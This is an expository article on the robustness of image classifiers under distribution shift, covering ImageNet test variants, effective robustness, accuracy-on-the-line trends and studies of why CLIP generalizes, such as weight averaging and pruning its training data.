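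For each of these two sets, the tables also give every model's accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, according to OpenI's *Validation and Benchmark Results*, a copy of timm's guide to the files. This comparison, which Meta's six-set average lacks, shows how much accuracy a model loses and how its rank changes, without the number of classes distorting the result.

The guide also warns that the ordinary validation images are not a true test set, because developers use them to choose between versions of a model during training. This probably makes ordinary accuracy look slightly too high, and the drop on other sets slightly too large. The tables cover models with very different training data and image sizes, so they are better for looking up a model than for judging a training method.

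Samir Gadre, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues launched the DataComp competition in 2023. Hendrycks's list keeps the training images fixed and lets the method vary, whereas DataComp fixes the network, the training code and the amount of computation, and participants compete to choose the best training pictures and captions. The organizers' code tests each resulting CLIP-type model zero-shot on 38 datasets, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. A higher score therefore reflects better training data, which an open leaderboard doesn't control for.

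DataComp's overall score is the average over all 38 datasets, so a gain of ten points on ImageNet-A alone raises it by less than 0.3 points. A model can do well overall but poorly on ImageNet-A, so researchers interested in robustness need the separate results.

### How widely researchers use the sets

In its March 2026 edition, the research site Paper Digest ranked the ImageNet-C paper by Hendrycks and Dietterich as the sixth most influential paper from ICLR 2019, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In March 2025, the paper's GitHub repository had 1,060 stars (user bookmarks) and 149 forks (copies for further development). Ecosyste.ms lists 35,139 stars and 5,004 forks for timm, the PyTorch Image Models library.

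None of these figures shows how often people test models on the datasets. A researcher can cite the ImageNet-C paper for its definition of corruption robustness without running a model on its images, and most people who use timm probably want a ready-made classifier and never open the ImageNet-A results. Stars accumulate over the years, so they would not show a decline in testing. Conversely, a company can download ImageNet-C once and test hundreds of unpublished models on it without adding to any count.

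## Comparisons across hundreds of models

When the entries on a leaderboard differ in network, training data and code, readers cannot tell whether a robustness method did anything beyond raising ordinary accuracy. To test this, Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet classifiers through the same code in 213 test conditions, producing about a billion predictions in all. They downloaded most of the networks and trained the rest themselves.

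### The testbed and the line

The collection includes 78 standard models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet without specifically aiming for robustness. Another 86 models use a robustness method such as adversarial training or special data augmentation, and 30 were trained on far more data. The paper's own counts add up to 194 rather than 204. The test conditions include simulated corruptions, adversarial attacks, restyled pictures and seven natural shifts. Three of these shifts are ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The other four come from two collections of video frames, each scored once on single frames and once on the worst frame among up to 20 similar neighbours.

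For each shifted set, Taori and colleagues drew a chart with one point per model, placing ordinary accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical. Where a set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, they measured ordinary accuracy on the same classes. Both axes use the logit scale,

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which stretches the top of the range, where each point is a larger share of the remaining errors. The step from 90 to 95 percent takes up almost twice as much room as the step from 50 to 60. They then fitted a straight line to the standard models alone. Converted back to ordinary percentages, the line gives the shifted accuracy $\beta(x)$ to expect from a standard model with ordinary accuracy $x$:

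$$\beta(x)=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(m\,\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big)$$

where $m$ and $b$ are the fitted slope and intercept. On ImageNet-A they fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50, because of the bend there.

### Effective and relative robustness

The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above this line,

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues motivate the definition with two imaginary models. One falls from 80 percent to 75 under a shift, and the other from 90 percent to 76. The second has the higher shifted accuracy, by one point, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. The line that Recht's group fitted to plain accuracies on ImageNetV2, 1.11 times ordinary accuracy minus 20.2 points, can serve as a rough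 $\beta$. A standard model at 80 percent should then score 68.6 on the shifted set, and one at 90 percent should score 79.7. The first model's effective robustness is 6.4 points and the second's is −3.7.

Effective robustness, $\rho$, is easy to raise without improving the model. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that answers at random on a fixed share of images. If a model on the line has 80 percent ordinary accuracy and 68.6 percent shifted accuracy, replacing a quarter of its answers with random guesses lowers those scores to about 60 and 51.5 percent. On the line, 60 percent ordinary accuracy corresponds to 46.4 percent shifted accuracy, so the altered model has an effective robustness of about 5 points.

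For this reason, Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness. If $f'$ is the model $f$ after some robustness method, then

$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_2(f')-\text{acc}_2(f)$$

is the change in shifted accuracy. For the sabotaged model it is about −17 points. A useful method should have positive values of both $\rho$ and $\tau$. Adversarial training often fails this test. On the worst-frame version of one video set, adversarially trained models had an average $\rho$ of 6.7 points, but among the ResNet-50s the average $\tau$ was −8.5. They were steadier from frame to frame than other models of their low accuracy, and a user would still have been better off with an ordinary ResNet-50.

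### Which models left the line

Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, with an $r^2$ that rounds to 1.00 (an $r^2$ of 1 means that every point lies on the line). The $r^2$ was 0.95 and 0.83 on the single-frame video sets and 0.95 on ObjectNet. The ImageNetV2 result is the least surprising, since Recht's group copied ImageNet's collection method. ObjectNet is a much harder test of the pattern because it shows objects in unusual positions, such as chairs lying on beds.

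Most of the 86 models with a robustness method also stayed on or near the line for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Among models at least as accurate as ResNet-50, the main exceptions had trained on much more data, and even these were not far above the line on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had a $\rho$ of 2.1 points, several of Facebook's Instagram networks had 1.5, and Noisy Student had 1.1. Noisy Student's accuracy fell by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 predicted by the line, so its extra images and training closed about an eighth of the expected gap. A ResNet-101 trained on Google's 300 million JFT images was slightly below the line, at −0.2.

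Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second, and on subsets of its classes. Networks trained on less data were less accurate but stayed close to the same line. More images of the same kind therefore don't seem to add effective robustness, at least for datasets up to the size of ImageNet.

### The dispute over synthetic tests

The most contested finding, about ImageNet-C, was that effective robustness to corruptions only weakly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among models with a robustness method or extra data, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between the two, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation. For adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05. Some single corruptions correlated more strongly, such as brightness at 0.56, but training on them did not help much. A network trained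 on pictures with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point when tested on such pictures, compared with 12 for a normal network. On a video test it lost 18 points, and the normal network lost 19.

Nearly all models are within two points of the line on ImageNetV2, so a real benefit of corruption training could be too small to see in the 0.24 correlation there. The correlations with corruption robustness were higher on the single-frame video sets, at 0.61 and 0.52.

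An early version of this work appeared in late 2019 with results from only ImageNetV2 and one video set. Hendrycks and colleagues replied in 2020 with new natural test sets, including ImageNet-R. AugMix and DeepAugment together had improved results on ImageNet-R without raising ordinary accuracy. For a closer match to ImageNet-C, they used Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 photographs they had found by searching Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". The table compares ResNet-50 networks' errors on these photographs with their average errors on ImageNet-C's four simulated blurs.

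| Change to the ResNet-50 | Error on simulated blur (%) | Error on real blurry photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 58.7 |
| Adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |
| Speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 |
| Self-attention (CBAM) | 62 | 56.5 |
| Restyled images | 61 | 56.7 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 59 | 54.8 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 45 | 51.7 |

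The networks rank in almost the same order in both columns, and every change that helped on simulated blur also helped on real blur, but the gains were smaller. AugMix and DeepAugment together reduced error by 20 points on the simulated blurs and 7 on the photographs. With 1,000 photographs, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the small gains from speckle noise or self-attention are uncertain, while the 7-point gain is probably real. Hendrycks and colleagues called their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is too strong for a test of one kind of damage on a handful of networks. They collected no matching photographs of real fog, snow or sensor noise.

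Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their own testbed. A ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, and a ResNet-50 had 10.2. DeepAugment provided no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The correlation between corruption robustness and effective robustness on ImageNet-R was weak (0.35) across all the non-standard models, but it was 0.76 among those that used neither adversarial training nor extra data.

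So the two groups mostly agree on the measurements. The ImageNet-R result rules out the broad claim that methods developed on synthetic damage never help with natural shifts, but not the narrower claim that an average over many corruptions is a poor guide to natural shifts in general. Hendrycks and colleagues supplied some of the best evidence for the narrower claim. They trained networks to classify shopfronts in North American street photographs and tested them on shopfronts in France. An ordinary ResNet-50's error rose from 27.2 percent on North American shopfronts to 56.7 percent on French ones. With AugMix, the error on French shopfronts was 55.4 percent, and with DeepAugment it was 59.1 percent. Blurry photographs and embroidered lighthouses differ from ImageNet mainly in texture and fine detail, which augmentation also disturbs, but French shopfronts differ in architecture and design,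 which a network can't learn from warped or recoloured photographs of North American ones.

Robustness to natural shifts and robustness to artificial ones remained distinct in later models. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) compared more than 200 models by the share of their ordinary accuracy that they kept under each kind of shift. A large version of CLIP kept 94 percent on natural shifts but 68 percent on artificial ones, while Noisy Student kept 81 percent on natural shifts and 82 percent on artificial ones. None of the models kept 90 percent on artificial shifts.

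### How far the pattern extends

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues at Google reached a similar result in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), using 39 models and 23 robustness measures. To test how much each measure shows about a model beyond its ImageNet accuracy, they trained a simple program to guess which of 12 families a model belonged to, first from ImageNet accuracy alone and then with one or two robustness scores added. Most scores improved the guesses very little. The most useful ones came from video or from separately collected pictures, and the least useful from altered copies of ImageNet photographs.

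Miller and colleagues extended the comparison beyond ImageNet, using more than 3,000 trained models. Many of the models classified images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, and others classified satellite images or animals photographed by automatic cameras. They used the probit scale, which is similar to the logit scale.

| Training data | Shifted test | $R^2$ of the line | Models |
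|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A newly collected copy (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated Gaussian noise | 0.44 | – |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
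| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

Even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training picture, fell on the same line as deep networks on several of these shifts. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images moved it along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues include the wildlife cameras among their precise trends, although the trend there is less precise for networks trained from scratch. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line on the wildlife camera images, but stayed on the usual line for satellite images and CIFAR-10.2.

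Where a line this tight holds, a developer who picks the best model on ordinary images has also picked the best one for the shifted images. According to *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), the rate at which pairs of networks agree also follows a line in such cases. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so developers can use it to estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled images.

### Why there should be a line at all

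Existing theory did not lead anyone to expect this. It limits how far shifted accuracy can stray from ordinary accuracy but says nothing about where within those limits a model will land. Miller and colleagues offer a simple case in which a line does appear. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and each image is a list of $d$ numbers scattered around the centre $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A classifier that weighs the numbers by a list $\theta$ and looks at the sign of the total has accuracy

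$$\text{acc}_1=\Phi\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift move the centres to $y(a\mu+k\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and change the spread to $c\sigma$. Substituting these values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2)=\frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)+\frac{k}{c\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

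The first term is a straight line on the probit scale, with the same slope for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed one.

Under this model, the line should also fail when pretraining data contain information about $\Delta$, because $\theta$ is then no longer independent of it and the classifier can end up above the line. Gaussian noise weakens the fit for another reason. Real images vary far more in some directions than in others, and plain noise adds the same amount of variation in all of them, which changes the relative spread. Miller and colleagues checked this by giving the noise the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, and the $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is a success for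 such a crude model, though the model doesn't explain why simulated fog fits so well.

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start instead from the fact that classifiers make similar mistakes. Suppose three networks have accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 percent, and each correctly classifies every image that the weaker ones do. Then all three are right on 60 percent of the images, only the better two are right on another 10 percent, and only the best is right on a further 10 percent. If a shift changes the size of both 10-percent groups by the same ratio, the three networks stay exactly on a line. Mania and Sra prove that the networks stay close to a line if the ratios are not too different. For a shift as large as the one to ImageNetV2, the middle network can be at most 5.5 points off the line. If the networks made their mistakes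 independently, it could be 16.3 points off under a shift of the same size.

They checked the assumption on 66 ImageNet networks. In every pair, the weaker network was right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 9 percent of images, and in most pairs the figure was below 5 percent. If this explanation is right, the line depends on the models as much as on the shift, and a network that makes unusual mistakes could fall off the line.

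### Where the line weakens or reverses

Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread. The shifted test images come from a hospital whose slides were not in the training data. Networks with 95 percent ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from 50 percent, the level expected from guessing, to 95 percent on these images.

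Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a downward-sloping line for the same images. They took ten networks already trained for the task and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random starts and one to ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, the versions with higher ordinary accuracy did worse at the new hospital. A training method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features made this pattern much clearer. The pattern disappeared when they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, which is roughly how earlier studies had chosen their models. They also found reversals of varying strength on four of five other datasets.

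A reversal can occur when an image feature helps in one setting and misleads in another. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) gives a small controlled example with trucks and buses. When the share of white trucks in the training images rose from 75 to 90 percent, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2 percent, but the detection score for trucks on an unbiased test set fell by 21 percent. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data and irrelevant features together can be enough to turn the correlation negative.

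Language models that accept images face a similar trade-off. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), two such models trained on more examples with misleading cues got better at new examples of that kind and worse at ordinary ones. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods for predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data also fail on datasets where misleading cues are strong, but did not fail on another dataset that the researchers divided into groups without such cues.

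The clearest reversals come from tissue slides, birds and vehicles. These tasks have few classes, and a single cue can dominate them. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and many cues, which may be why its lines are so regular. Hospitals and carmakers have more reason to worry about reversals than the ImageNet charts suggest.

### What a survey of existing models cannot settle

Other developers decided how to train most of the 204 models that Taori and colleagues compared, and they usually changed several things at once. The ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes is above the line, but the ResNet-101 trained on far more JFT pictures is not. The difference could come from the quality of the labels, the variety of the pictures or the training itself, and the chart cannot separate these. Feuer and colleagues had the same problem. The three models that met their standard for natural shifts all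 learned from captioned pictures, used at least 400 million of them, and were large and thoroughly trained. Any one of these properties might have been unnecessary.

The 204 models are also not independent, because some are close variants of one another. They include AlexNet with three sizes of the same smoothing filter, and more than a dozen ResNet-50s that differ only in which corruption they trained on. The correlation therefore partly reflects which models researchers happened to release, and the jump from 0.35 to 0.76 on ImageNet-R shows how much the choice of models can matter. The line is least certain at the highest accuracies. The best standard models reach about 85 percent on ImageNet, so Noisy Student's 1.1 points, at 88.4 percent, are measured from an extension of the line beyond the models that define it.

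Djolonga and colleagues found that testing a trained network on larger images often raised its accuracy considerably on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but changed it much less on ImageNetV2. Networks in the testbed take images of different sizes, so resolution could also explain part of a model's height above the line.

Djolonga and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They pretrained a wide ResNet-101 on between 1 million and 13 million pictures from the full ImageNet, for different lengths of time, and then trained each copy further on the 1,000 classes. Errors on the shifted sets were generally 20 to 30 percent lower with the most data and longest training than with the least data and shortest training. Using the wide network instead of a ResNet-50 cut errors by a further 5 to 20 percent. This is firmer evidence that scale causes better results on shifted images. However, they reported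 reductions in error rather than effective robustness, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain exceeds what the models' accuracy on standard ImageNet would predict.

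## CLIP and experiments on training data

In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP became the first model with substantial effective robustness on all the usual natural test sets, according to *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021). CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways at once, and researchers have since run many experiments to find out which of these differences explain its robustness.

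### How CLIP learns

CLIP learned from 400 million pictures that OpenAI had collected from the web along with the text that accompanied them. It consists of two networks, an image encoder $g$ and a text encoder $h$, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. At each training step CLIP receives a batch of $B$ pictures $x_i$ and their captions $t_i$, and has to work out which caption belongs to which picture. In OpenAI's version $B$ was 32,768. Training reduces

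$$-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right],\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{\cos\big(g(x_i),h(t_j)\big)}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that CLIP also learns. The first term is small when each picture is much closer to its own caption than to the others, and the second when each caption is much closer to its own picture. Researchers call this a contrastive loss.

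For zero-shot classification, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the caption closest to the picture.

### Equal on ImageNet, far apart elsewhere

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that has exactly the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet.

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
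| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 |

The CLIP models narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted data by up to 75 percent across the seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues listed.

CLIP's advantage on ImageNetV2 is the smallest in the table but may be the most impressive. The line that Recht's group fitted for ImageNetV2 predicts 64.4 percent for a model with 76.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet. The ResNet-101 is almost exactly on that line, while CLIP is 5.7 points above it. The best earlier models were about 2 points above. The 74-point difference on ImageNet-A is harder to interpret because the test's images were selected for being misclassified by a ResNet-50, which lowers the score of any model that makes the same mistakes as a ResNet. CLIP's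 score therefore partly reflects how different its mistakes are, as well as how few it makes.

Some of CLIP's advantage on the seven sets also comes from its flexible list of classes, which is useful but has little to do with how well the model recognizes images. A user can type in a class such as "person" that ImageNet lacks. Using each test set's own class names raised average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through gains of 26.9 and 8.3 points on the two video sets.

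### What happened when CLIP studied for the test

Radford and colleagues next used ImageNet's training labels to fit a linear classifier to CLIP's features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 percent, a gain that had taken the field about three years. Accuracy also rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, but it fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. Average accuracy over the seven shifted sets fell slightly.

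OpenAI's announcement post, *CLIP*, proposes a "cheating hypothesis", which holds that ordinary classifiers' benchmark scores overstate their ability because they train on the benchmark's own data, like a student who revises only from past exam papers. Zero-shot CLIP does not train on that data. The linear-classifier result fits this hypothesis, but Radford and colleagues were more cautious in their paper. They wrote that they had no confident explanation and warned that a zero-shot model can still rely on coincidental patterns shared by its web training images and the test images.

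The adapted model lost almost all of its effective robustness, mostly because its ImageNet score rose, which raised the accuracy that the line predicts on shifted pictures. Its actual accuracy on those pictures fell by only about a point on average. Smaller amounts of ImageNet data had a similar effect. With 16 labelled photographs per class, a linear classifier on CLIP's features matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but did worse on the shifted sets.

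### Averaging the weights

Adjusting all of CLIP's parameters, the usual way to prepare a model for a particular job, does real damage. Wortsman and colleagues found a simple remedy, which they call WiSE-FT. They kept a copy of the original parameters $\theta_0$, trained CLIP further on ImageNet to get new parameters $\theta_1$, and then averaged the two, number by number:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

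The table shows their results for the same CLIP model, with $\alpha=0.5$ in the last row.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 |
| Final layer trained on ImageNet | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 |
| All layers trained on ImageNet | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 |
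| WiSE-FT, all layers | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 |

Full training lowered CLIP's scores by 12 points on ImageNet-A and 9 on ImageNet-R. The averaged network regained all of those points and scored higher than both of the networks it was made from on every test set, including ImageNet. It also runs as fast as either of them, because it is a single network.

It is surprising that averaging the two models' weights works, because averaging two networks that started from different random values usually gives a network no better than guessing. Here the trained network started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. Wortsman and colleagues could explain more when only the final layer changes, since averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class. The zero-shot model tends to be more confident on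 shifted pictures and the trained one on ordinary pictures, so when they disagree, the average usually favors the model that is better on that kind of picture. Wortsman and colleagues left open why averaging works when the whole network is trained.

They recommend $\alpha=0.5$ when nothing is known about the images the model will face. Choosing the best value by looking at the test scores would have added only half a point to the average on the shifted sets, so the result does not depend on tuning $\alpha$ to those sets. The method also helped on satellite and wildlife camera images, where zero-shot CLIP got less than 30 percent right. Researchers have since applied it to language models. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), averaging the weights of an early and a late version of a model combines the varied answers of the early version with the accuracy of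 the late one.

Their experiments also show the risk of choosing a model by its ImageNet score. Two training runs that differed only in step size ended within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart on shifted pictures. The accuracy line predicts accuracy on shifted pictures well across networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, but poorly across different ways of fine-tuning the same pretrained model.

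### Captions or pictures?

WiSE-FT preserves CLIP's robustness but does not show where it came from. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions in training, the captions in testing, and the contrastive loss.

They ruled out the number of pictures as an explanation because Taori and colleagues had found that networks trained on fractions of ImageNet stay close to the same line. That is a long extrapolation, since CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many pictures as the full ImageNet training set contains.

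To test the effect of the captions, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both captions and class labels. They traced 463,622 ImageNet photographs back to Flickr and recovered their titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained a CLIP-type model on the pictures and text, and an ordinary classifier with the same kind of image network on the pictures and labels. Both models followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP-type model from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from all 400 million captions, raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

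They then tried the reverse, keeping web pictures and removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr pictures that does make CLIP-type models more robust when they are trained on it. They started from a network trained with SimCLR, a method that uses no text and learns to match two altered copies of the same picture. To turn it into a classifier, they searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave them rough labels for 11 percent of the pictures. The classifier scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 percent for a CLIP model trained on all the captions, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

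The last two candidates, the prompts and the contrastive loss, did no better. The team tried more than a hundred combinations of class names and caption templates, some with random words added. A few raised effective robustness, but only by lowering ordinary accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. Networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses gained little or no effective robustness.

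After ruling out other explanations, Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from a more diverse training distribution, and that captions helped only indirectly, by making it possible to use varied pictures without paying anyone to label them. Their experiments show that YFCC's pictures produce more robust models than ImageNet's, but they don't measure diversity or vary it separately from the other differences between the two collections. Other results suggest that diversity isn't all that matters. A model trained on a mixture of two sources usually has an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone, although the mixture should be more diverse than either.

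Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, disputed the claim that the training method hardly matters. They also trained ordinary classifiers on labels found by searching captions. On pictures from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, these classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP-type models trained on the same data, but on YFCC they were always less robust. This is compatible with Fang's YFCC result because Fang's classifier had first learned from all the pictures, including those whose captions named no ImageNet class, while Feuer's method discards such pictures.

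Feuer and his co-authors also showed that the choice of training pictures strongly affects accuracy. A CLIP-type model trained on 2 million random YFCC pictures averaged 5.4 percent on the shifted sets. A model trained on 2.2 million pictures whose captions matched a list of class terms averaged 10.8 percent. ImageNet accuracy also rose, from 11.9 to 16.7 percent, so not all of the gain on the shifted sets is extra robustness.

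Scores this low weaken nearly all the controlled experiments. Few universities can train a model as good as OpenAI's even once, let alone several times with one change each. Feuer and colleagues found that trends among weak models did not always continue among stronger ones, and they built a smaller test with 100 classes so that both kinds of model could reach high accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called it an open question which of CLIP's differences made it robust. There is strong evidence, however, that the choice of pictures matters a great deal, and later researchers studied which properties of the pictures made the difference.

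### Pictures that resemble the test

"The Many Faces of Robustness", the 2020 paper that introduced ImageNet-R, said it was unclear whether the test was a real shift for a network pretrained on Instagram, which contains a lot of artwork. The network may simply have learned to recognize cartoons by training on them.

The same could be true of CLIP. It reads printed text in pictures fairly well, but it recognized only 88 percent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a very easy test on which people score 99.75 percent. OpenAI attributes this to CLIP generalizing poorly to images that its training data did not cover. Radford and colleagues had checked the training data for copies of test pictures and found a median overlap of 2.2 percent over 35 datasets. The copies rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points, but a check for copies doesn't detect a different drawing of the same animal.

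Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, directly tested whether CLIP's accuracy depends on close resemblance between test and training pictures. They measured the similarity of two pictures by comparing the lists of numbers that an existing CLIP model computes for them. Accuracy rose with similarity to the training data. A CLIP model trained on LAION got 35 percent of sketches right when LAION contained nothing much like them, and up to 69 percent when it contained a copy.

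They then removed pictures from a LAION set of about 200 million until it was no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet is. For each test picture $t_i$, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture $x$ that was more similar still:

$$\text{delete } x \text{ if } s(t_i,x)>\max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t_i,z)\ \text{ for any } i$$

They did this separately for each test set, training a new CLIP model from scratch each time. The training data always included ImageNet's training images.

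| Test set | LAION pictures removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1 million | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.3 million | 59.7 | 59.8 |

The losses in accuracy were small. After the removal, the model still got 44.8 percent of the sketches right, while a model trained only on ImageNet with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to get about 14 percent. Close resemblance to individual test pictures therefore explains only a small part of CLIP's advantage. For ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 there was little to remove, because LAION is about as similar to these sets as ImageNet is.

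The researchers pointed out a gap in their method. If a test picture was a sketch of a dog, they removed very similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats, horses and chairs. A model could learn what sketches look like from those, learn what dogs look like from photographs, and combine the two.

### Removing a whole style

A year later, an overlapping group closed this gap. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) set out to remove every drawing, painting and similar rendition from LAION. They labelled 19,000 pictures from LAION and 12,000 from the test sets by hand, as natural if they kept the fine texture of real objects, as renditions if their textures were flat or simplified, and as ambiguous if they mixed the two. They then used these labels to train programs to sort the rest, with settings strict enough that about 98 percent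 of the pictures in each pile would belong there.

This gave them 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. They also found that the earlier experiment, from 2023, had left millions of drawings in place. At least 6.4 percent of the pictures in its most heavily pruned training set were renditions, compared with at least 0.4 percent in ImageNet.

The researchers trained CLIP models on three sets of 57 million pictures. The scores below are averages over test sets from which they removed pictures of the wrong kind. ImageNet-R, for example, contains quite a few pictures with natural textures.

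| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural pictures (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained no renditions, while accuracy on natural pictures stayed about the same. The first two rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same number of pictures and the same training method. The pattern also held for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, which makes it less likely that a larger collection of photographs would close the gap.

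Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new domains. The evidence is strong for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and it supports the 2020 warning about Instagram. But on the photographs in ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, their models trained only on natural pictures were as far above the ImageNet line as those trained on all of LAION. Drawings therefore cannot explain that part of CLIP's robustness, and the 2023 experiment makes close copies an unlikely explanation too. The web's photographs themselves seem to help, perhaps because they show a wider range of angles, settings and clutter.

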